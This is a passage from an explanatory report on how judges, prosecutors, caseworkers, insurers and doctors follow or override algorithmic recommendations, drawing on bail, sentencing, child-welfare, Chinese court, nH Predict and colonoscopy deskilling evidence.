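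Both estimates may be too high, because the law also required employees to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been reacting to a risk level they would not have heard before the law. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The "low" label raised leniency by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react equally strongly whenever they hear the label, they had heard it in about 80% of the earlier cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect near its cut-off at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. The 80% is rough, since the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could be due to chance.

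Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low-risk, yet leniency towards them rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 66%.

### Reputational cover and other explanations

Albright interprets the results as evidence of reputational cover. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger. If the law recommended release, the judge can share the blame with the legislature. This is closely related to recommendation dependence, but here following the advice reduces the blame for a mistake. A penalty for going against the advice would have had little effect in Kentucky, because going against it meant requiring money bail, and nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

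Judges' behaviour before elections gives this interpretation some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra compliance does not seem to have made their decisions more accurate. But judges who became harsher before an election would also detain more high-risk defendants. The evidence for reputational cover would be stronger if the judges in the study had kept releasing low-risk defendants at the usual rate.

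Albright cites a similar finding from US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. But the agency changed the software's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

The Kentucky records do not show what judges feared, and other explanations fit them too. The recommendation may have informed judges about risk, since the risk labels ranked defendants without giving the probability that any of them would miss court or reoffend. A judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant a 40% risk might have inferred from the recommendation that the true figure was lower, and become more lenient without thinking about blame. This explanation is less convincing for the misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whom judges presumably already considered safe.

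Judges may also have been respecting the legislature's wishes. Kentucky passed the law after a large rise in its incarcerated population, and some judges may have shared its aim or felt bound by it. The comparison with high-risk defendants cannot rule this out, because the law encouraged leniency only towards defendants rated below high risk. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excludes those offences because this change could have altered the mix of defendants.

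What we should expect from consensus-trained systems depends on which explanation is right. A tool built on specialists' past verdicts could protect the reputation of a doctor who followed it, since the doctor could say that most specialists would have done the same. If Kentucky's judges were mainly deferring to elected lawmakers, software without a law behind it would probably have less effect.

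More lenient bail decisions did not necessarily keep many people out of jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This is compatible with Albright's results, which concern only the first bail decision. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. Megan Stevenson, who analysed the Kentucky law before Albright, found that release rates rose at first and then fell back.

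### Unequal effects by race

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) estimated that it raised leniency by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges were lenient with the two groups about equally often, at 31% and 30%. Afterwards, white defendants were more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score and recommendation.

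Most of the racial difference arose because some judges changed their behaviour more than others. When Albright's model allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a higher share of Black defendants responded less, by about 4 points for every additional 10 percentage points.

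Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation gives judges less political cover in racially mixed places. Something else about those places could be responsible, because the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether a county was rural. Whatever the cause, the judges who most resisted the recommendation and kept to their old habits were often the ones deciding Black defendants' cases, so those defendants faced money bail more often than white defendants with the same score elsewhere in the state.

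### Whether judges' overrides were right

Albright's study shows that a recommendation can change judges' decisions, but it does not show whether judges who override one are right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using records of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's tool, which was trained on outcomes, scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest score for rearrest. Judges also saw information that the tool did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted.

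The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. We can't easily tell how many of these overrides were warranted, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, and a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one by releasing more people.

To deal with the second problem, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone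 below a given score. The researchers could estimate how the whole group below that score would have behaved by following the trend in misconduct as judges' release rates for that group approached 100%.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, so it is unlikely that most judges were trying to prevent one kind of misconduct at the expense of another.

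The 10% who beat the algorithm would be about six of the 62 judges, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, so comparisons between the two groups are only suggestive. The more accurate judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but were similar to the rest in years of experience and political affiliation. In a survey, they placed more importance on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges placed more on demographic factors such as race.

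The less accurate judges also reacted more strongly to alarming cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in later cases, though the arrest had almost no bearing on those defendants' risk. Judges sometimes know a decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but most judges in this city seem to have been poor at telling such facts from vivid but irrelevant ones.

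These findings appear to conflict with the Dane County trial, where following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. The Dane County commissioner's overrides were mostly lenient, and the analysis counted it as a mistake to impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well. He could therefore improve on the tool by being less strict overall. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so a judge could beat the algorithm only by making better choices about which defendants to release.

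They also cite mixed evidence from other professions. One study found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. Another found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients would respond to treatment. But a third found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more about when guidelines should not apply.

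### Virginia's sentencing records

Judges can also override a tool while accepting its prediction, because they have aims that its designers did not include. Since 2002, courts across Virginia have used a risk worksheet for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. The state developed it from records of which offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years, so it is outcome-trained. If someone scores below a cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative such as probation, treatment or a shorter term in a local jail.

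In the 2016 fiscal year, judges followed 42% of the worksheet's recommendations for an alternative sentence and overrode the other 58%. Individual judges' acceptance rates ranged from 7% to 85%. Judges also gave an alternative sentence to 23% of the people who scored above the cut-off, for whom the worksheet did not recommend one.

A survey sent to all 161 of the state's circuit judges, of whom 85 replied, helps explain the overrides. About half said they always or almost always considered the worksheet, and another third said they usually did. But seven in ten rated the local alternatives to prison as less than adequate, and three-quarters said more programmes would change their sentencing. Judges also used alternatives more in districts with more treatment available. Many of the overrides may therefore reflect a shortage of treatment places, in which case a more accurate tool would do little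 to reduce them.

The recommendation still had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) compared people just below and just above the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, the worksheet did not reduce the overall incarceration rate, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

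Judges' treatment of young people is one likely reason. The worksheet gives young offenders higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. The worksheet raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 20-year-old from prison despite a high score may fully agree with the prediction. Data on reoffending can't show whether the departure is warranted, because that depends on how much weight a sentence should give to blame. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so their decisions were easier to evaluate.

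The published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In the 2019 version, though, judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the worksheet had the most influence.

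Virginia also provides some evidence that risk scores give judges reputational cover. The state introduced a separate risk tool for sex offenders, which could recommend longer sentences for high scorers but not shorter ones for the rest. Average sentences nevertheless fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, because they could point to it if the offender committed another crime. Several judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

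### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether staff could recognise a wrong score. Since 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have used a tool that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 when deciding whether the county should investigate. The tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Because officials and courts decide on removals, the tool is trained partly on the judgment of the system that uses it.

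In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova explained that the fault had caused the software to calculate some scores from incorrect data. They worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own opinion.

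This is more direct evidence than an override rate of whether people were right to depart from a score, but it concerns only errors caused by faulty data, which can make a score clash with what is in the file. Like the planted errors in the medical experiments, these are probably easier to notice than mistakes the software learned from its users' own profession. Even the correct score is only an estimate of risk, so departing from a wrong score does not guarantee the right decision for the child.

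Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of Allegheny County's decisions and interviewed staff for a 2022 paper. The tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, but workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. Discretion narrowed a racial gap there but widened one in Kentucky. The smaller gap shows that the workers' overrides were not simply random, though it does not prove that they made better decisions about individual children.

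### Advice built from past sentences

Federal sentencing guidelines come closer to a consensus-trained system. When the US Sentencing Commission wrote the first guidelines in the 1980s, it analysed about 10,000 reports on past cases and used earlier sentencing practice as a starting point, but it departed from that practice in some areas. For example, it called for prison more often in white-collar cases because it thought judges had granted probation too readily, and it tied drug sentences to minimum terms that Congress had set. Federal judges must consider the guidelines but, since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, do not have to follow them.

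As with the admissions scores, agreement between sentences and guidelines is a poor measure of influence, because judges might have chosen the same sentences without the guidelines. In a 2012 study that Albright cites, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl avoided this problem by using calculation errors in the worksheets for Maryland's sentencing guidelines. About a tenth of the worksheets contained errors, so two similar offenders could receive different recommendations for no legal reason.

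The mistaken recommendations changed the sentences. For drug offences, the effect was about half as large as the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences would suggest, so much of the apparent compliance was agreement that would have existed anyway. There was no detectable effect on sentences for property offences, perhaps because judges had handled so many of these cases that they did not rely on the worksheet. Maryland's judges followed some wrong advice, while Allegheny's staff rejected wrong scores more often than right ones. These findings are compatible because people can follow bad advice less often than good advice and still follow a lot of it.

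In 2021, the Sentencing Commission launched an online tool, the Judiciary Sentencing Information platform, that is closer to a pure summary of past decisions. A judge enters the applicable guideline, the offence level and the offender's criminal history category, and the platform shows the average and median sentences that matching offenders received over the previous five years. It does not predict reoffending or recommend a sentence. Unlike the deviation alerts in Chinese courts, described in the next section, it also does not warn a judge who departs from the usual range.

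Even so, judges may treat an average as the normal sentence. Suppose five matching offenders received 20 months and five received 60. Both the average and the median are 40 months, a sentence no judge imposed. The judges may have had good reasons for the difference, such as addiction or family responsibilities, that the categories leave out. If later judges moved towards 40 months, their sentences would enter the next set of figures and make 40 look more like a consensus than it was.

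It is hard to measure how much the platform influences judges because the Commission made it available to every federal judge at once, so there is no comparison group. The Maryland results suggest that it could influence judges in cases where they lack experience, but the worksheets there recommended a sentence, whereas the platform only describes the sentences other judges gave. The Commission could test the platform's influence by including its figures in randomly selected case reports that judges receive before sentencing.

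### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

People can override a recommendation often and still be influenced by it. After the Kentucky law, judges still overrode the recommendation for about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants, even though it had raised leniency by about 50%. The override rate also depends on where policymakers set the cut-off. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 instead of 14 would have matched the existing level of leniency. With that cut-off, the override rate would have been lower even if every judge had made the same decisions.

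A low override rate does not necessarily show deference either. The Dane County commissioner's decisions matched most of the PSA's recommendations even when he could not see them, and seeing them raised his agreement only modestly.

This problem is worse for consensus-trained systems, because their developers try to reproduce the decisions that people already make. If a tool predicts 80% of an office's decisions, staff who never look at it will appear to override it 20% of the time. If the developers raise that to 90%, the apparent override rate will fall to 10%, even though staff are no more deferential than before.

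The override rate is an even poorer guide to the quality of decisions. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it at similar rates, for similar kinds of defendants and across similar risk scores, so the court could have learned almost nothing about which judges were best by counting overrides.

To learn more, an institution could ask staff in a random sample of cases to record a decision before they see the advice, and later check the results where it can. It could also ask for specific reasons, since an auditor cannot learn from "flight risk" what the judge knew that the checklist had missed. But asking for reasons can change decisions. Six in ten of the Virginia judges surveyed thought judges would grant more alternative sentences if they had to explain refusals in writing. Two-thirds opposed such a rule,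 and several objected to the extra time it would take.

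## Reported cases where departures are flagged or penalised

Asking people to explain an override has a different effect when the explanation goes to their boss. In some Chinese courts, software warns a judge or the judge's superiors when a draft ruling differs from earlier ones. In the United States, patients suing an insurer allege that it disciplined staff for departing from a tool's predictions. In both cases, the organisation applies the pressure, and the software makes departures easier for managers to see. The evidence comes from fieldwork, court filings and press reports, so it is much more useful for describing this pressure than for measuring it.

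### How Chinese courts check a judge's draft

If a Chinese judge's ruling conflicts with one that the same court or a higher court gave in a similar case, the court's president and the head of the judge's division should begin a supervision procedure. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* explains that this policy of "similar judgments for similar cases" followed reforms between 2014 and 2017, in which the Supreme People's Court stopped requiring judges to get their superiors' approval before issuing a judgment. The court ended the requirement because it left judges open to improper interference. But some local courts that had already dropped it found that their judges applied the law inconsistently, so the Supreme People's Court adopted the policy.

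Since 31 July 2020, judges across China have had to search for similar cases when the court's adjudication committee will discuss a case, when a court president or division head is supervising it, when no clear or consistent rule applies, or when a search seems necessary for another reason. They start with the Guiding Cases, a set of rulings (229 by May 2024) that the Supreme People's Court has selected and edited. If they find nothing there, they work down through other rulings of that court, the provincial high court and the courts nearer their own level. Judges must "consult and follow" a Guiding Case with similar facts, but they may treat the other rulings only as a reference.

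Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* draws on fieldwork and official documents to describe software that compares a judge's draft with earlier rulings or internal guidelines and issues an alert if the draft differs. Some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leaders before going ahead. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide which cases count as similar. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Superiors no longer have to read a draft to find out that it is unusual, because the software flags it automatically.

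The alerts are reliable only if the software compares a draft with similar cases. The Diplomat reports that judges complained the cases suggested by the early systems were not similar enough to be useful. If the same matching produces the alerts, a judge may have to defend a draft that looks unusual only because the software compared it with the wrong cases. Experienced judges felt they did not need the systems, but inexperienced judges were willing to learn from them.

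### What it costs to explain a departure

In McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model, only mistakes carry a penalty, but a judge who has to justify a departure to superiors bears a burden even when the departure is right.

Take the earlier bail example, in which jailing a harmless defendant costs 1 and releasing a dangerous one costs 3, so the judge should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. Suppose that releasing someone against a recommendation to jail costs the judge an extra *k* in time, effort and standing, whatever the defendant goes on to do. If the risk is *p*, the judge releases the defendant only when

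3*p* + *k* ≤ 1 − *p*, which means *p* ≤ (1 − *k*) ÷ 4.

With *k* = 0.4, the threshold falls from 25% to 15%. With *k* above 1, the judge jails even a defendant known to be harmless.

Nobody has estimated *k* for Chinese courts, and it probably varies. A fair-minded court president might quickly accept good explanations and reject careless ones, and the requirement would then mostly discourage bad departures. But the president has not heard the evidence, and the alert shows only that the draft is unusual.

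Luo found that judges tended to start with the outcome the software recommended and then look for precedents to support it. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province, where software can draft a whole judgment from templates, called the result "multiple-choice justice". Luo explains how a departure becomes burdensome for a judge, but gives no figures for how often alerts occur or how often court leaders accept a judge's reasons, so we cannot tell how many departures judges abandon.

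### What judges do in published rulings

In published judgments, by contrast, judges often ignore earlier cases. Between 2019 and 2021, parties cited a Guiding Case in 622 published cases or groups of linked cases. The courts gave no response in 524 of these, although the Supreme People's Court requires one. They responded in the other 98 and followed the Guiding Case in only 24 of those. A judge could decline to follow one with a single sentence saying that the facts were different.

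In the most frequently used Guiding Case, the court awarded full compensation to an elderly pedestrian whose brittle bones had contributed 25% to the injuries from a traffic accident. Other courts have mostly refused to apply it outside traffic accidents, and some have cut compensation by 80% or 90% where the victim already had a serious disease. No appeal court is known to have expressly overturned a ruling because the judge had not followed a Guiding Case. A few appeal courts have sent cases back because the lower court had not responded to a party's citation or had not searched for similar cases.

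These rulings show how judges respond to the parties, not to their superiors, so they don't contradict Luo's account. Judges put the results of their searches in a part of the file that the parties and their lawyers cannot see. If a judge changed a draft after an alert, the published version would look like any other ruling. The public database also covers at most about 70% of judgments, even in its better years.

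China's national rules on similar cases do not require judges to explain in writing every rejection of the software's advice, although that claim spread with press coverage in 2022. The rules require a search only in some cases and let judges disregard most of what they find. When a party cites a Guiding Case, the judgment should give reasons for not following it, but most courts ignored even that rule. Luo describes a duty to justify departures that set off an alert, which is narrower than a duty to explain every rejection. Some courts may have stricter internal rules, but the claim is unproven for Chinese judges as a whole.

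### Shanghai's 206 system

Shanghai's "206" system is a consensus-trained system in the full sense, because its developers trained it on past verdicts. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe how prosecutors use it:

1. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, such as a theft.
2. The software looks for patterns in a database of millions of cases, using more than 50 factors. They include the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.
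3. The prosecutor sees similar cases, a suggestion about whether to detain the suspect, and a predicted sentence.
4. In plea negotiations, the prosecutor may show the suspect the prediction. If it is three to five years, for example, the prosecutor can offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Cases with this kind of plea make up 87% of criminal cases in China.
5. The prosecutor recommends a sentence to the judge, who accepts or rejects it.

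Using data from Shanghai's prosecutors, Wu and Lin found that cases took 23% less time with the system. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with its help, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it. Prosecutors may have used the system more in simple cases, which would explain part of both differences.

The higher acceptance rate is also weak evidence of better sentencing. A tool trained on verdicts should bring prosecutors' recommendations closer to what judges usually impose, whether or not the usual sentence is right. If judges had long given unemployed defendants needlessly harsh sentences, prosecutors who followed the tool would recommend similar sentences, and judges would accept more of their recommendations.

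Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that when prosecutors saw the predicted sentence first, they found it very difficult to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. Wu and Lin also found that the system made it easier for prosecutors and judges to avoid blame by attributing a wrong sentence to the software or its developer. This resembles the reputational cover that Albright proposed to explain the behaviour of Kentucky's judges.

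Defence lawyers cannot use the system and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. They have the strongest incentive to point out that a case is unusual, but they cannot check which cases the system compared it with. A suspect who is shown a prediction of three to five years has little basis to dispute it. If the suspect pleads guilty and receives three years, the prediction will appear accurate even if a trial would have led to a shorter sentence.

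### The official case for consistency

Chinese officials defend these systems mainly by saying they reduce workload and improve fairness. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports that, according to the information centre of the Supreme People's Court, AI cut judges' average workload by more than a third and, from 2019 to 2021, saved the public 1.7 billion working hours. The centre belongs to the court that promoted the system, so these figures are not independent. But some of the savings are easy to believe. One judge used a similar-case search to find the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry, which spared the parties the cost of proving it.

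The argument from fairness is stronger. Two people who commit the same theft should not receive very different sentences because they had different judges, and Goldberg's study of psychologists showed how much of the variation between expert judgments can be inconsistency. Alerts could also expose corruption, since a judge who takes a bribe to be lenient will often have to depart from the usual sentence. But they would miss a bribe for a ruling within the normal range, and court leaders could use them to pressure an honest judge. The reforms ended routine approval by superiors to prevent that kind of interference.

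Luo argues that the reforms are partly meant to control judges, because the Communist Party has long seen their discretion as a political risk and now wants to limit it even in routine cases. The dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice?*, which covers 2013 to 2022, traces the reforms more to a belief among China's intellectual and ruling elite that justice must be scientific to be legitimate and fair, and that automation will make it so. The two explanations are compatible, since an official who thinks each type of case has one scientifically correct answer will tend to treat a departure as an error to correct, and may not ask what the judge noticed.

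### nH Predict and the 1% target

In the American case, the tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought in 2020. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate a length of stay and a discharge date.

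Doctors and insurers help decide when a stay ends, so a model of past stays such as nH Predict partly reproduces their decisions, even though it looks like a system trained on later outcomes. If insurers had often stopped paying too soon, the software would have learned to predict stays that were too short.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents, reported on by the health news outlet STAT in 2023, that set a target for that year of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software projected. The lawsuit's plaintiffs allege that managers disciplined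 and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care.

For a single patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. Suppose an employee oversees 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The predictions add up to 1,000 days, and the target allows a difference of 10 days. If two patients each need an extra week, the employee will miss the target unless others leave early. Such a target permits departures from individual predictions but limits their net total, and a good medical reason does not raise the limit. A Chinese judge, by contrast, can at least hope that a superior will accept the reasons for departing in a particular case.

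### The insurer's account and the state of the lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group denies that the software decides anyone's coverage. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company calls nH Predict a "care support tool". It says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and that they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who review each patient's clinical information. The company also points out that Medicare covers these stays only for patients who need daily skilled care that they cannot practically get elsewhere, and that Congress wanted private Medicare plans to control costs. An insurer can therefore have a legitimate reason to end a stay that a patient's own doctor would have continued.

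Both accounts could be partly true. Even if a physician made every decision to deny care, the prediction could have influenced which cases the coordinators approved and which they referred. If coordinators had to keep stays close to the predictions, they would have had a reason to refer patients who reached their predicted discharge date, even when they would otherwise have approved more days.

The courts have not decided whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to continue. Those claims depend on whether the insurer broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.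 Tunheim had to treat the allegations as true at that stage of the case.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents analysing nH Predict, along with performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that the judge refused requests for the source code and for all disciplinary records. No witness had yet testified in a deposition when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) in August. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone in a similar position. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

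| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the prediction | Internal documents reported by STAT | UnitedHealth Group denies the complaint's version; no court finding |
| Managers disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from predictions | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth Group denies it; no court finding |
| Only physicians deny care | Declarations filed by UnitedHealth Group | Plaintiffs say the software replaced physicians' judgment; no court finding |
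| The denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict | Senate investigation in 2024, as reported by Becker's | An official finding about timing, not about the cause |

Of these figures, only the Senate's comes from an official investigation. It is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth brought its own staff and review procedures as well as its software, and any of them could have increased denials.

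### Why 90% is not the error rate

The Estate of Gene B. Lokken alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", because more than 90% of claim denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or hearings before administrative judges. At most, this figure describes the denials that patients appealed. It excludes the denials they did not appeal and all decisions to approve care.

According to Potter, private Medicare plans as a whole decided nearly 50 million requests for prior approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The reversals therefore came to about 10% of denials and about 0.6% of all decisions. Based on the appeal results alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the other denials were correct, to about 98%, if every denial that nobody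 appealed was also wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all denials. But many patients in nursing facilities are too ill to appeal or do not know how, so many wrong denials may go unchallenged. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study cited in its footnote covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. UnitedHealth denies the 90% figure and says it appears to describe the wider Medicare Advantage market rather than its own plans.

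A reversed decision may have been reasonable when it was made, since the patient may have supplied new medical evidence afterwards. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth paid claims that reached the last stages of appeal to avoid a final ruling. If that is true, some reversals were tactical and are weak evidence of whether the patient qualified for care.

Reversals also do not measure how accurately nH Predict estimates length of stay. Comparing its predictions with actual stays would not reliably measure this either. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home because of the cost, the prediction will appear exactly right.

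### Measuring the pressure

We cannot tell from either case how common such pressure is. Patients sue when they believe an insurer has harmed them, and researchers visit courts that have adopted unusual technology. A patient who recovered on the predicted day has no reason to sue, and a judge who fixed a careless draft after an alert may never mention it. There is also no comparison group that had the same software without the pressure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

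The records in the Lokken case could provide some of the missing evidence. If evaluations or pay depended on matching the predictions, the documents should show it. If the target changed decisions, denials should have clustered more tightly around the predicted discharge dates after naviHealth introduced it. Researchers would then need to know what happened to the patients. An increase in falls or returns to hospital among those who left near the predicted date would suggest that staff had followed predictions they should have overridden, while stable health would support the insurer's view that the extra days were unnecessary.

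Potter notes that naviHealth also served Humana, another large insurer, which faces a similar lawsuit. If the two insurers gave their staff the same predictions but different targets, comparing their decisions would help separate the software's influence from the managers'. In China, researchers could similarly compare courts that only show judges similar cases with courts that also alert the judges' superiors.

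## Evidence on effects over months and years

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections lasted an hour or less. The court records cover years, but they do not show whether officials became worse at judging cases on their own. A tool could improve today's decisions and still do harm over time. People may lose skills they no longer practise, developers may retrain the tool on decisions it has already influenced, and people's judgments may become more alike. Researchers have followed professionals over months or years mainly to study loss of skill. Most of the evidence on retraining and on judgments becoming more alike comes from short experiments, simulations and chat logs.

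### Skill in unassisted colonoscopies

A doctor can correct a tool that misses something only if she still has the skill to find it herself. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for such a loss because clinics often record how many examinations find at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Like the aneurysm software, it is probably consensus-trained, although the main study does not describe the training.

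*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The equipment automatically turned the software on some days and off on others, so the 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted colonoscopies, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

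The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but other changes may have contributed to it. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that such experienced doctors would lose a skill within three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead.

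Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean.

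The results with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the unassisted rate before the software was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. If nothing else had changed, this would mean that introducing the software did not improve detection even when doctors were using it. A change in patients or workload would more easily explain both this result and the fall in unassisted detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may overstate the software's benefit because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

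Doctors may also have shifted their attention to other tasks, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call skill reallocation in a letter with the same title as the study. A doctor who expects the software to spot adenomas might spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

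### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

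| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

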